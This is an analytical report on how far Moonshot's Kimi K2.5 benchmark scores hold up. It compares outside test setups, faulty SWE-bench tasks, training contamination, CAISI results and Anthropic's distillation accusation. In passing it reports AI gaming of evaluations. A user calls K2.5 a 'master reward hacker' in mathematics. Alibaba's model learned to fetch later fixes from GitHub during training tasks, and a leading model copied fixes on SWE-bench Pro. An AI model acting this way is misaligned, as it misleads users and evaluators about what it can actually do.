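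Artificial Analysis found K2.5 slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro and level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This supports Moonshot's claim that K2.5 is close to the leaders, and the comparison is fairer than Moonshot's because one firm tested all four models. However, K2.5's 4.5-point lead over Claude in Moonshot's comparison seems to disappear in this one.

VideoMMMU has had less outside scrutiny. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first of 22 models with 87.6%, but it uses the figure Google published, so the ranking doesn't independently confirm the score. K2.5's 86.6% was 8.7 points above the site's average of 77.9%.

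### Can these tests still separate strong models?

MMMU-Pro could still separate some models when K2.5 came out. Gemini 3 Pro scored more than 10 points above Claude Opus 4.5's result without tools, and 13 points above its own predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the gaps among K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were small enough that chance or test setup could have affected their order.

By autumn 2026, the benchmark barely separated the leading models. On a leaderboard dated 1 September from Vals AI, another testing company, the top nine models scored between about 88.2% and 90.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, 1.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost less than a tenth as much per token. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. Newer models are similarly close on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, where GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89%.

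These scores are above 85.4%, the top of the estimated range for human experts. Some of the questions that models still miss may be faulty or ambiguous, as many were on Humanity's Last Exam, but finding out how many would require an audit.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model used the images, because the filter against text-only guessing was both old and lenient. It kept a question even if two of its four models always answered correctly without the images. Moonshot could have checked how much this mattered by running K2.5 on the standard version without the images, but it published no such score.

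There is some evidence that seeing does matter. Claude's 3.3-point gain from cropping suggests that it had missed details in some images. K2.5 also came close to Gemini on MMMU-Pro despite recalling about half as many facts on SimpleQA Verified, which would be surprising if MMMU-Pro mainly tested memory.

The four models' scores were even closer on VideoMMMU, within 3.2 points of each other, and all were at least 10 points above the students' 74.4%. Moonshot didn't publish K2.5's knowledge gain or its scores on the three types of question, either of which would have been more informative than its overall score of 86.6% alone.

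### Why did image input matter for an open-weight model?

According to Artificial Analysis, K2.5 was the first leading open-weight model to accept images. Its main open-weight competitors (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and MiMo-V2-Flash) accepted only text, as did Moonshot's earlier flagship models.

Open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL could already read images, but developers who wanted the strongest open-weight model for reasoning or coding had to give up images or add a second model to describe them. Descriptions lose information. If the second model describes a chart as "rising steadily", the first can't read off the value for a particular year. With K2.5, a hospital or law firm with the hardware could analyse confidential scans on its own computers, using the same model that wrote its reports or code.

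Adding images can also make a model worse at text, at least temporarily. Moonshot tested three ways of mixing images and text in training, with the same total amount of each. The model trained with images from the start, at 10% of the mix, scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, compared with 39.0 for the one where they were added late, at 50%. It was also slightly better on text and code.

Later in training, Moonshot trained K2.5 on visual tasks with reinforcement learning, and its scores on text tests rose as well. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 84.7% to 86.4%, and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 84.3% to 86.4%. Moonshot concludes that the visual training improved K2.5's performance on text. That is possible, but Moonshot reports no comparison with a model that got the same amount of extra training on text alone. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is also only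 about four questions out of 198.

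## How good was K2.5 at repairing software?

K2.5 scored 76.8% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, solving about 20 fewer than Claude Opus 4.5 and three more than Gemini 3 Pro. Each company tested its own model in its own setup. When outsiders ran the models in a shared setup, K2.5 fell further behind Claude and lost its lead over Gemini.

### From a bug report to a pass or fail

One of the tasks comes from the algebra library SymPy. Its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function missed the solution *x* = 0 whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*. In the user's example, *n* is 5, *a* is 17 × 17 and *p* is 17. The function didn't return 0, although 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

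The model gets this report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It might search the code for the function, open the file, add a few lines that include 0 among the solutions when *a* is a multiple of *p*, run the user's example to check the result, and submit the change.

The hidden tests then decide whether the model passes. In this task they are unfair, because they cover three reported problems and the model sees only one of the reports. The original programmers had fixed all three problems in one change, which, among other things, made the function work when *p* isn't a prime number. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

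### How did Moonshot get 76.8%?

Moonshot ran K2.5 in a framework it built and hasn't published. K2.5 had six tools, according to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*. One ran commands, four viewed, created or edited files, and the last submitted the finished work. Moonshot also wrote system prompts specifically for changing large codebases.

K2.5, like Claude, got its best scores with thinking mode off, possibly because a model repairing code can try a fix and read the error message, which may replace some of the reasoning it would otherwise do in advance. Moonshot didn't publish the score with thinking on, so users can't tell how much the setting matters. Choosing the better of two settings can also inflate a score, but luck would probably add only a few tenths of a point because the scores are averaged over five runs.

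The makers of the other three models published less about their setups. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports averages over five trials with a 200,000-token context window. OpenAI doesn't describe the agent software it used for GPT-5.2 or give the number of runs.

### What happens when every model gets the same setup?

The SWE-bench maintainers compare models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands in a bash shell and read the output. It has no special editing tools, and every model gets the same prompt. Vals AI uses the same agent for its own SWE-bench leaderboard. Alibaba's Qwen team tested K2.5 and Claude with both this agent and a fuller one, SWE-agent, for the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

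| Tester | Agent | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | K2.5 against Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each model's maker | Its own | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | −4.1 |
| SWE-bench maintainers | mini-SWE-agent | 70.8 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 74.2 | −6.0 |
| Vals AI | mini-SWE-agent | 70.0 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.4 | −6.4 |
| Alibaba | mini-SWE-agent | 70.8 | 77.8 | – | – | −7.0 |
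| Alibaba | SWE-agent | 73.2 | 78.2 | – | – | −5.0 |

K2.5 trails Claude by 5 to 7 points in these runs, compared with 4.1 points in the makers' figures. A gap of 6 points on 500 tasks is just over two standard errors. K2.5 also drops below Gemini, by 3.4 points in the maintainers' run and 6.4 in Vals AI's run.

Comparing scores from different rows would be misleading. Claude scored 76.8% in the maintainers' run, the same score Moonshot reported for K2.5, so those two figures would make the models look equally good.

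The maintainers' scores in the table come from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), a blog post with commentary by an AI model. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the same scores for Claude and GPT-5.2 but 71.4% for K2.5. The labels in his description of the chart seem to have slipped by one bar, and Tabbit's comparison of coding agents lists K2.5 at 70.8%, as the table does. Gemini isn't in Willison's top ten, though a score of 74.2% would have put it there, so that score probably comes from an older version of the agent. The maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of the agent aren't necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model call a tool.

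The maintainers and Vals AI used the same agent, but their scores for GPT-5.2 differed by three points. Reasoning effort may partly explain the difference. Tabbit lists GPT-5.2 in the maintainers' older runs at 71.8% with high effort and 69.0% without that setting. OpenAI reported 80.0% with the still higher "xhigh" setting.

K2.5 may have lost more than Claude in the shared setups because of how the testers ran it. Moonshot got its best result with thinking off, but the maintainers' entry for K2.5 is labelled "high reasoning". K2.5 also had only bash in mini-SWE-agent, without the editing tools from Moonshot's framework. It scored 2.4 points higher with SWE-agent than in Alibaba's run with the simpler agent, while Claude scored only 0.4 points higher, so K2.5 seems to depend more on a suitable setup.

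Vals AI also breaks down its results by how long developers expected each task to take. K2.5 solved 85% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, close to Claude's 88%. On the 261 tasks estimated at 15 minutes to an hour, K2.5 solved 66% and Claude 75%. This group accounts for about 23 of the 32 extra tasks that Claude solved. On the 42 tasks estimated at one to four hours, K2.5 solved 31% and Claude 40%.

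Results from the shared setups also weaken Moonshot's claim that K2.5 was the best open-weight model for coding. The only other open-weight model in Moonshot's table was DeepSeek-V3.2, which K2.5 beat in both of Alibaba's runs and in Vals AI's. But MiniMax-M2.1, another open-weight model, scored 74.8% in Vals AI's run, 4.8 points above K2.5. With SWE-agent, Alibaba measured MiniMax-M2.1 at 74.8% and GLM-4.7 at 74.2%, both above K2.5's 73.2%. With mini-SWE-agent, K2.5 led each of them by 0.4 points. On this test, K2.5 was among the best open-weight models of January 2026, but not clearly the best.

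### Why did the US government measure K2 Thinking 15 points lower?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, had found a much larger drop with K2 Thinking, Moonshot's previous reasoning model. Moonshot reported 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 56.2% when it tested the model in November 2025.

US models also scored lower in CAISI's runs than their makers had reported. GPT-5 got 63.0%, compared with OpenAI's figure of 74.9%, and Claude Opus 4 got 66.7%, compared with Anthropic's 72.5%. Vals AI's scores for K2 Thinking and GPT-5 are between the makers' figures and CAISI's.

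| Model | Its maker | Vals AI | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 63.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5's lead | 3.6 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

CAISI's setup seems to have been harder for every model, so most of K2 Thinking's 15-point drop may have little to do with Moonshot. But K2 Thinking lost about 3 points more than GPT-5 in CAISI's runs and 5 points more in Vals AI's. K2.5 later lost more points than Claude, too.

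Several differences between setups can cause drops like these. The agent may offer fewer tools or stop the model after fewer steps. It may also require a format that the model handles badly. If the software can't read the model's commands, the model will fail even if it knows how to fix the bug. When Alibaba tested whether models could follow the formats of five coding environments, K2 Thinking's accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 91.8%, and GPT-5.2's ranged from 14.0% to 84.0%.

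An agent can also handle a model's earlier reasoning in a way that doesn't suit the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Moonshot's method for managing context in thinking mode didn't work with the standard agent, so Moonshot tested K2.5 without thinking.

An open-weight model's scores also depend on which company runs it, because anyone can host a copy and some do it badly. In the launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot recommends its own service for reproducing its scores and offers a tool for checking how accurately other companies run the model. Closed models can have hosting problems as well. Anthropic made its test environment more reliable and then measured Gemini 3 Pro at 56.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 2.5 points above the score in Moonshot's table.

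Testers don't always run the same tasks, either. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses 484 of the 500 tasks in its SWE-bench runs because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. It says OpenAI used only 477 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its 74.9% would have been 71.5% on the full set. Epoch also reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its agent, environments and token limits, although the models were the same.

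CAISI's published scores show that a maker's own setup can produce a far higher score than a competent outside tester gets, but they don't show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

### How many of the tests were faulty?

A better setup can't help a model pass a test that rejects correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found.

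They judged that about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults, which is 16% of the whole test. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way. In 18.8%, they checked for something that wasn't in the report, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One task that required a particular solution involves pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted pylint's diagrams to show type information that programmers had written in their code. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as the tests start, even though the user's report doesn't include the name.

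OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all the tasks had errors. Even so, the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty are four times the 20-task gap between Claude and K2.5.

If all 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. But by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in Vals AI's run, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, even if it solved every other task. A model can pass some of the faulty tests with a lucky or well-informed guess, or because it already knows the original fix.

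### Had the models already seen the answers?

OpenAI found clear signs that some models had seen solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new setting named edit_only that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

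To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get a model to reveal details it hadn't been given, and a judge model rated how much it revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of the problem description. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini recalled a task's description and fix from the task's ID number.

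OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the test in training. It stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to do the same. GPT-5.2 was slightly behind Claude on the test at the time, so OpenAI had little to lose by dropping it, but the evidence of exposure included OpenAI's own models.

OpenAI didn't question any Kimi model, but K2.5 could easily have seen the answers to SWE-bench in training. Moonshot's training data included issues, code reviews and commit histories from the internet, the same kind of material that makes up SWE-bench.

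Other researchers found signs of recall too. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on material outside the benchmark. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks and recalculated the scores of the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would reduce a score of 76.8% to about 68%. The drops were under 10% on tasks estimated to take less than an hour but over 20% on those estimated to take one to four hours.

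Models are less likely to have memorised newer tasks. On SWE-rebench, which is regularly updated with new issues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5% in December 2025, about 20 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks may be harder, so the difference doesn't measure how much Gemini had memorised.

A model can also find the answer during the test. Its copy of the project may contain later changes, including the fix, or the model may be able to download them. Alibaba removed later changes from its training tasks, but its model learned to reconnect to GitHub and fetch them. Epoch deletes later changes and blocks network access. Moonshot doesn't mention either precaution in its notes on coding tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention them in their launch posts.

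All of this makes a four-point gap hard to interpret. If Claude recalled the hidden requirements of 20 more tasks than K2.5 did, its lead would reflect memory rather than skill. If K2.5 recalled more, K2.5's true deficit would be larger than 4.1 points. If both recalled about the same number, the effects would mostly cancel.

Memorization may not explain most of Claude's lead. *BenchChecker* found the largest effect on tasks estimated to take one to four hours, but in Vals AI's run those tasks made up only 4 of the 32 extra tasks Claude solved. The 5-to-7-point gaps in shared setups are better evidence of a real difference in skill than the 4.1-point gap between the makers' own results, although all of these results depend on the same faulty tasks.

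### Did the gap grow on harder tests?

Moonshot published results on eight other coding tests. An asterisk again marks a rival's score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Test | What the model does | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | K2.5 against Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs Python projects | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | −4.1 |
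| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repairs projects in several languages | 73.0 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 65.0 | −4.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Makes longer changes to projects | 50.7 | 55.4* | 55.6 | – | −4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Works in a command line | 50.8 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 | −8.5 |
| CyberGym | Finds known security flaws | 41.3 | 50.6 | – | 39.9* | −9.3 |
| PaperBench | Writes code to reproduce research papers | 63.5 | 72.9* | 63.7* | – | −9.4 |
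| SciCode | Solves scientific coding problems | 48.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 56.1 | −0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming puzzles | 85.0 | 82.2* | – | 87.4* | +2.8 |
| OJBench | Solves competition problems | 57.4 | 54.6* | – | 68.5* | +2.8 |

K2.5 trailed Claude by about the same margin on all three tests of repairing or extending existing projects, even though both models scored about 25 points lower on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified. The gap was roughly twice as large on Terminal-Bench, CyberGym and PaperBench. K2.5 beat Claude on programming puzzles and competition problems, where Gemini beat both. K2.5's standing against Claude seems to depend more on the kind of task than on its difficulty. It did relatively well on self-contained problems and worse on long jobs that involve many tools and files.

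The Terminal-Bench gap calls for some caution because the test is so small and because Anthropic gave Claude a thinking budget of 128,000 tokens, while Moonshot had to run K2.5 without thinking.

Moonshot ran Claude itself on only one of the three repair tests, SWE-bench Pro. It measured Claude at 55.4%, higher than anyone else in these sources did, and K2.5 scored 50.7%. According to aggregoctt's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, a repost of a news report, OpenAI told reporters that Claude scored 52.0% and Gemini 43.3%. Alibaba measured Claude at 51.6% and 50.2%. Moonshot evidently didn't handicap Claude here, which makes Claude's 4.7-point lead over K2.5 more credible. If K2.5's score and OpenAI's figure for Gemini are comparable, K2.5 was well ahead of Gemini on this test.

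Alibaba also ran K2.5 and Claude on the harder tests with the same agents:

| Test | Agent | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-agent | 63.7 | 71.7 | 8.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | mini-SWE-agent | 62.3 | 71.8 | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | SWE-agent | 47.3 | 51.6 | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 42.8 | 50.2 | 7.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus-2, JSON format | 49.4 | 57.3 | 7.9 |
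| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus-2, XML format | 38.8 | 58.4 | 19.6 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the gaps were about the same as the 5.0 and 7.0 points that Alibaba measured on Verified with the same two agents. K2.5 also beat the other open-weight models in Alibaba's Pro comparison with both agents. On Multilingual, the gap to Claude was wider than on Verified, and K2.5 scored about 10 points below Moonshot's figure.

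K2.5's Terminal-Bench score depended heavily on whether the same commands were written in JSON or XML. It scored 49.4% with JSON, close to Moonshot's 50.8% in that format, but 10.6 points lower with XML. Claude's score changed by only 1.1 points. A developer whose software uses XML would find K2.5 much weaker than Moonshot reported.

SWE-bench Pro also had serious faults. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for Verified in February 2026 but later withdrew that advice. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces another coding test, dates the withdrawal to July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best published score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%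 in eight months.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The second most common fault, after problems with the grading software, was a test that required something the instructions didn't state. They also report that a leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

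On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 scored 97.5%. Dan and colleagues didn't test K2.5 or the three closed models it was compared with in January, so the effect of the broken tasks on the SWE-bench Pro gap is unknown.

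## Did outside testers confirm the scores, and what did they cost?

Outside testers agreed that K2.5 was the strongest open-weight model when it came out, but still behind the leading closed models. It trailed those models by much more on unusual problems than on Moonshot's headline tests. K2.5 was cheap to run compared with the closed models, but not compared with other open-weight models.

### How did K2.5 do across ten tests?

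Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. K2.5 scores 47 on version 4.0 of the index, where large open-weight models average 26, according to the firm's *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. According to its launch-day analysis, *Kimi K2.5*, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had higher-ranking models, and none of those were open-weight.

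Humanity's Last Exam is the only one of Moonshot's five headline tests in the index. The index's other nine tests cover skills such as command-line work, scientific coding, reading long documents and following instructions. The index therefore checks K2.5's general ability, but not most of the headline scores.

One of the ten, GDPval-AA, measures office work such as preparing presentations and analyses. Models can browse the web and run commands, and all of them use the same agent software. K2.5 got an Elo rating of 1309. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict how often one competitor will beat another:

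expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the first competitor's rating minus the second's. Artificial Analysis put K2.5's expected win rate against GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader, at 66%, which corresponds to a lead of about 115 points.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, lists GDPval-AA results on a different scale. GPT-5.2 scored 48, Claude Opus 4.5 45, K2.5 41 and Gemini 3 Pro 35. These results are some of the best evidence for K2.5's ability to do long tasks, because Moonshot didn't run the models or choose the settings.

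K2.5 did worse on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate was 64%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 64% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and declined the rest.

K2.5 scored −11 on the test, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 64% wrongly and declined the rest. If *a* is the share it got right, then *a* − 0.64(1 − *a*) = −0.11. K2.5 therefore got about 32% of the questions right and 43% wrong, and declined to answer about a quarter.

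Artificial Analysis called the hallucination rate comparatively low, and it was down from K2 Thinking's 74%. But all three rivals had better overall scores. Mowshowitz's *Kimi K2.5* lists GPT-5.2 at −4, Claude at +10 and Gemini at +13.

### How did it do on unfamiliar problems?

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each one, the model sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorised facts are little help because each puzzle has its own rule.

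K2.5 scored 11.8% on the puzzle test run by ARC Prize. ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. The winning entry in its 2025 competition, a system built for these puzzles, scored 24% on a private set at $0.20 per puzzle.

K2.5 also did poorly on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. It scored 46%, compared with 64% for Claude, 70% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5.2. It trailed Claude by 18 points, compared with 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified in the makers' own results.

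Kimi K3, the much larger model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows a similar contrast. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. Yet K3 came first on a leaderboard where people vote on web page designs. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish. These results are only indirect evidence about K2.5.

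K2.5's low ARC-AGI-2 score didn't reflect a lasting limit of Chinese models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from October 2026, at 78.1%.

### What did government and safety testers find?

CAISI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, though it tested an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, and a later one, K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the K3 testing, which CAISI did with the UK's AI Security Institute.

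Besides SWE-bench Verified, CAISI gave K2 Thinking seven tests of computer security, science, general knowledge and mathematics. The table below shows six of them.

| Test | Subject | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Computer security | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| CVE-Bench | Computer security | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
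| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

K2 Thinking scored close to GPT-5 on academic questions but 33.5 points lower on Cybench. CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but was still behind the leading US models.

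CAISI also tested for censorship by asking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measuring how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers matched. K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it matched about as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. K2.5 may behave similarly because it shares a base model with K2 Thinking, but these results don't establish that.

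Moonshot published little about K2.5's safety. Its main table includes no test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Mowshowitz criticised the company for having no stated strategy for catastrophic risks. The omission matters more for an open-weight model, because Moonshot can't monitor or recall downloaded copies.

### Did Moonshot tune K2.5 to the tests?

Some developers suspected Moonshot of "benchmaxxing", or optimising a model for well-known tests at the expense of everyday usefulness. A company can do this without training on the actual questions, for example by training on thousands of similar ones or adjusting the prompts until the score stops rising.

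Some of the evidence people cited was out of date. A blog post about the debate, *Kimi K2.5*, lists BrowseComp scores of 60.2% for K2.5 and 54.9% for GPT-5, but those figures come from the launch of an earlier Kimi model. The post also quotes Mowshowitz's prediction that Kimi would do worse on practical tasks than its scores implied. He had made the same prediction about an earlier model.

If tuning explains K2.5's scores, K2.5 should do well on famous public tests but fall further behind the same rivals on new, private or unusual ones. Small changes to the test setup should also lower its scores more than its rivals' scores.

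The WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 results fit that prediction. Mowshowitz called the WeirdML score "very telling". K2.5 scored only 3 points higher than K2 Thinking on WeirdML, compared with gains of 5.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.6 on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam without tools. K2.5 was also unusually sensitive to its setup on Terminal-Bench, where changing the command format lowered its score far more than it lowered Claude's.

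Some users had similar impressions. One who tried K2.5 on non-agentic problems felt it was a year behind the leading models. Another called it a "master reward hacker" in mathematics, meaning that it tried to appear correct without solving the problem.

Other results don't fit. K2.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on GDPval-AA in a setup that Moonshot didn't control. It trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by about as much on SWE-bench Pro as on the older and better-known SWE-bench Verified. AI podcast host Nathan Labenz had it transcribe a scanned document as a private test. Chinese models had previously done far worse than US ones on this test, but K2.5 matched Gemini 3 and came just short of Claude Opus 4.5.

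K2.5 also did badly on some well-known tests in the table, such as SimpleQA Verified. Moonshot could have tuned the model for these tests or left them out.

The weak results may have other explanations. Mowshowitz notes that people often configure open-weight models badly, which makes early tests of them hard to trust. Developers of the rival models may also have trained them more on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which was a prominent test by then. A reputation for benchmaxxing can also become outdated. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert said Alibaba's Qwen models once had that reputation but had since become "legitimately fantastic".

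The results point more to uneven abilities than to a model that is good only at tests. Moonshot trained K2.5 heavily on searching, using tools, reading documents and writing code, and it did well on outside tests of some of those skills. Its headline scores are a poor guide to how well it handles problems unlike those it was trained on.

### Did Moonshot train K2.5 on Claude's answers?

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of secretly using Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry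 practice begins.

Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, focusing on tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic didn't publish the metadata or specify which Kimi model had benefited. It also competes with Moonshot and used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, so it isn't a neutral source. Moonshot doesn't appear to have replied publicly. In its technical report, published before the accusation, Moonshot attributes the example responses used in fine-tuning to K2, K2 Thinking and in-house expert models.

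Some users had already suspected a connection because K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude when it had no system prompt. That is weak evidence by itself, since text written by Claude is common online and one user reported that K2.5 also called itself GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A writing-style analysis that Mowshowitz cites found K2.5 more similar to Grok and GLM-4.7, although it linked K2 Thinking to Claude.

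Even if the accusation is true, K2.5 answered the questions itself, so users can expect the same performance. Copying Claude can't fully explain the results, because K2.5 beat Claude on BrowseComp and on most of the image and video tests.

If the accusation is true and K2.5's coding skill came largely from Claude, its scores would overstate what Moonshot could do without access to US models. Distillation could also pass on contamination, because Claude had memorised some SWE-bench solutions and a model trained on its answers could have learned any it repeated.

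The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. If each contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion, or about 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to turn K2 into K2.5. But fine-tuning needs far less data than that earlier training, and a small set of good examples can have a large effect.

### Who can repeat the tests?

Anyone with enough hardware can download K2.5 and test it. Moonshot released the weights in a compressed format that stores most numbers in 4 bits, so the files total about 595 gigabytes. One user ran K2.5 at 24 tokens per second on two linked Mac Studio computers, a setup that others estimated to cost $20,000 or more.

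At that speed, Humanity's Last Exam would take about a month. K2.5 wrote about 24,000 tokens per text question without tools, so all 2,500 questions would take about 60 million tokens if the image questions needed as many. Moonshot's online service charges $3 per million output tokens, so an outsider could check the 30.1% score there for about $180, plus a little for the questions and the grading.

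The scores with tools are harder to reproduce because outsiders don't have Moonshot's SWE-bench framework and don't know which search engine Moonshot used. Even if they used the same search engine, the web pages would have changed.

Researchers can still run new tests on the January 2026 version of K2.5 because its weights are open and a downloaded copy stays the same. The maker of a closed model can change or withdraw it.

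### How does Moonshot check other companies' copies?

Most people who use an open-weight model rent access from a hosting company, and Artificial Analysis counts 17 services that offer K2.5. Moonshot AI acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that K2 performed inconsistently across such services and that users had no easy way to check.

A host can run the right weights and still get worse results. It may compress the numbers further to save memory, resize images incorrectly, or use the wrong temperature. It may also have a fault in its cache of intermediate calculations for earlier text, which might show up only in long answers.

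Small faults matter more in long tasks. If 1% of a model's tool calls fail and every failure ruins the task, about 37% of tasks with 100 calls will succeed (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In practice, a model can recover from many failures.

After releasing K2 Thinking, Moonshot received many reports of odd benchmark scores. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of them. Moonshot then fixed the temperature and top-p for thinking mode on its own service. But it kept finding differences between its service and others, so it expanded its verifier to six checks:

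| Check | What it is meant to catch |
| --- | --- |
| Settings | Services that accept the wrong temperature or top-p |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU-Pro | Errors in preparing different kinds of images |
| AIME 2025 | Cache faults and compression damage in long answers |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-bench | Problems in complete coding tasks |

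A service must pass the settings check before it takes the others. The tool-call check measures how closely the hosted model matches Moonshot's own copy in which prompts lead it to call a tool. If Moonshot's copy calls a tool on 80 of 100 prompts and the hosted model does so on 75, with 70 prompts in common, the F1 score is 2 × 70 / (80 + 75), or about 90%. The verifier also checks whether each call has the required structure.

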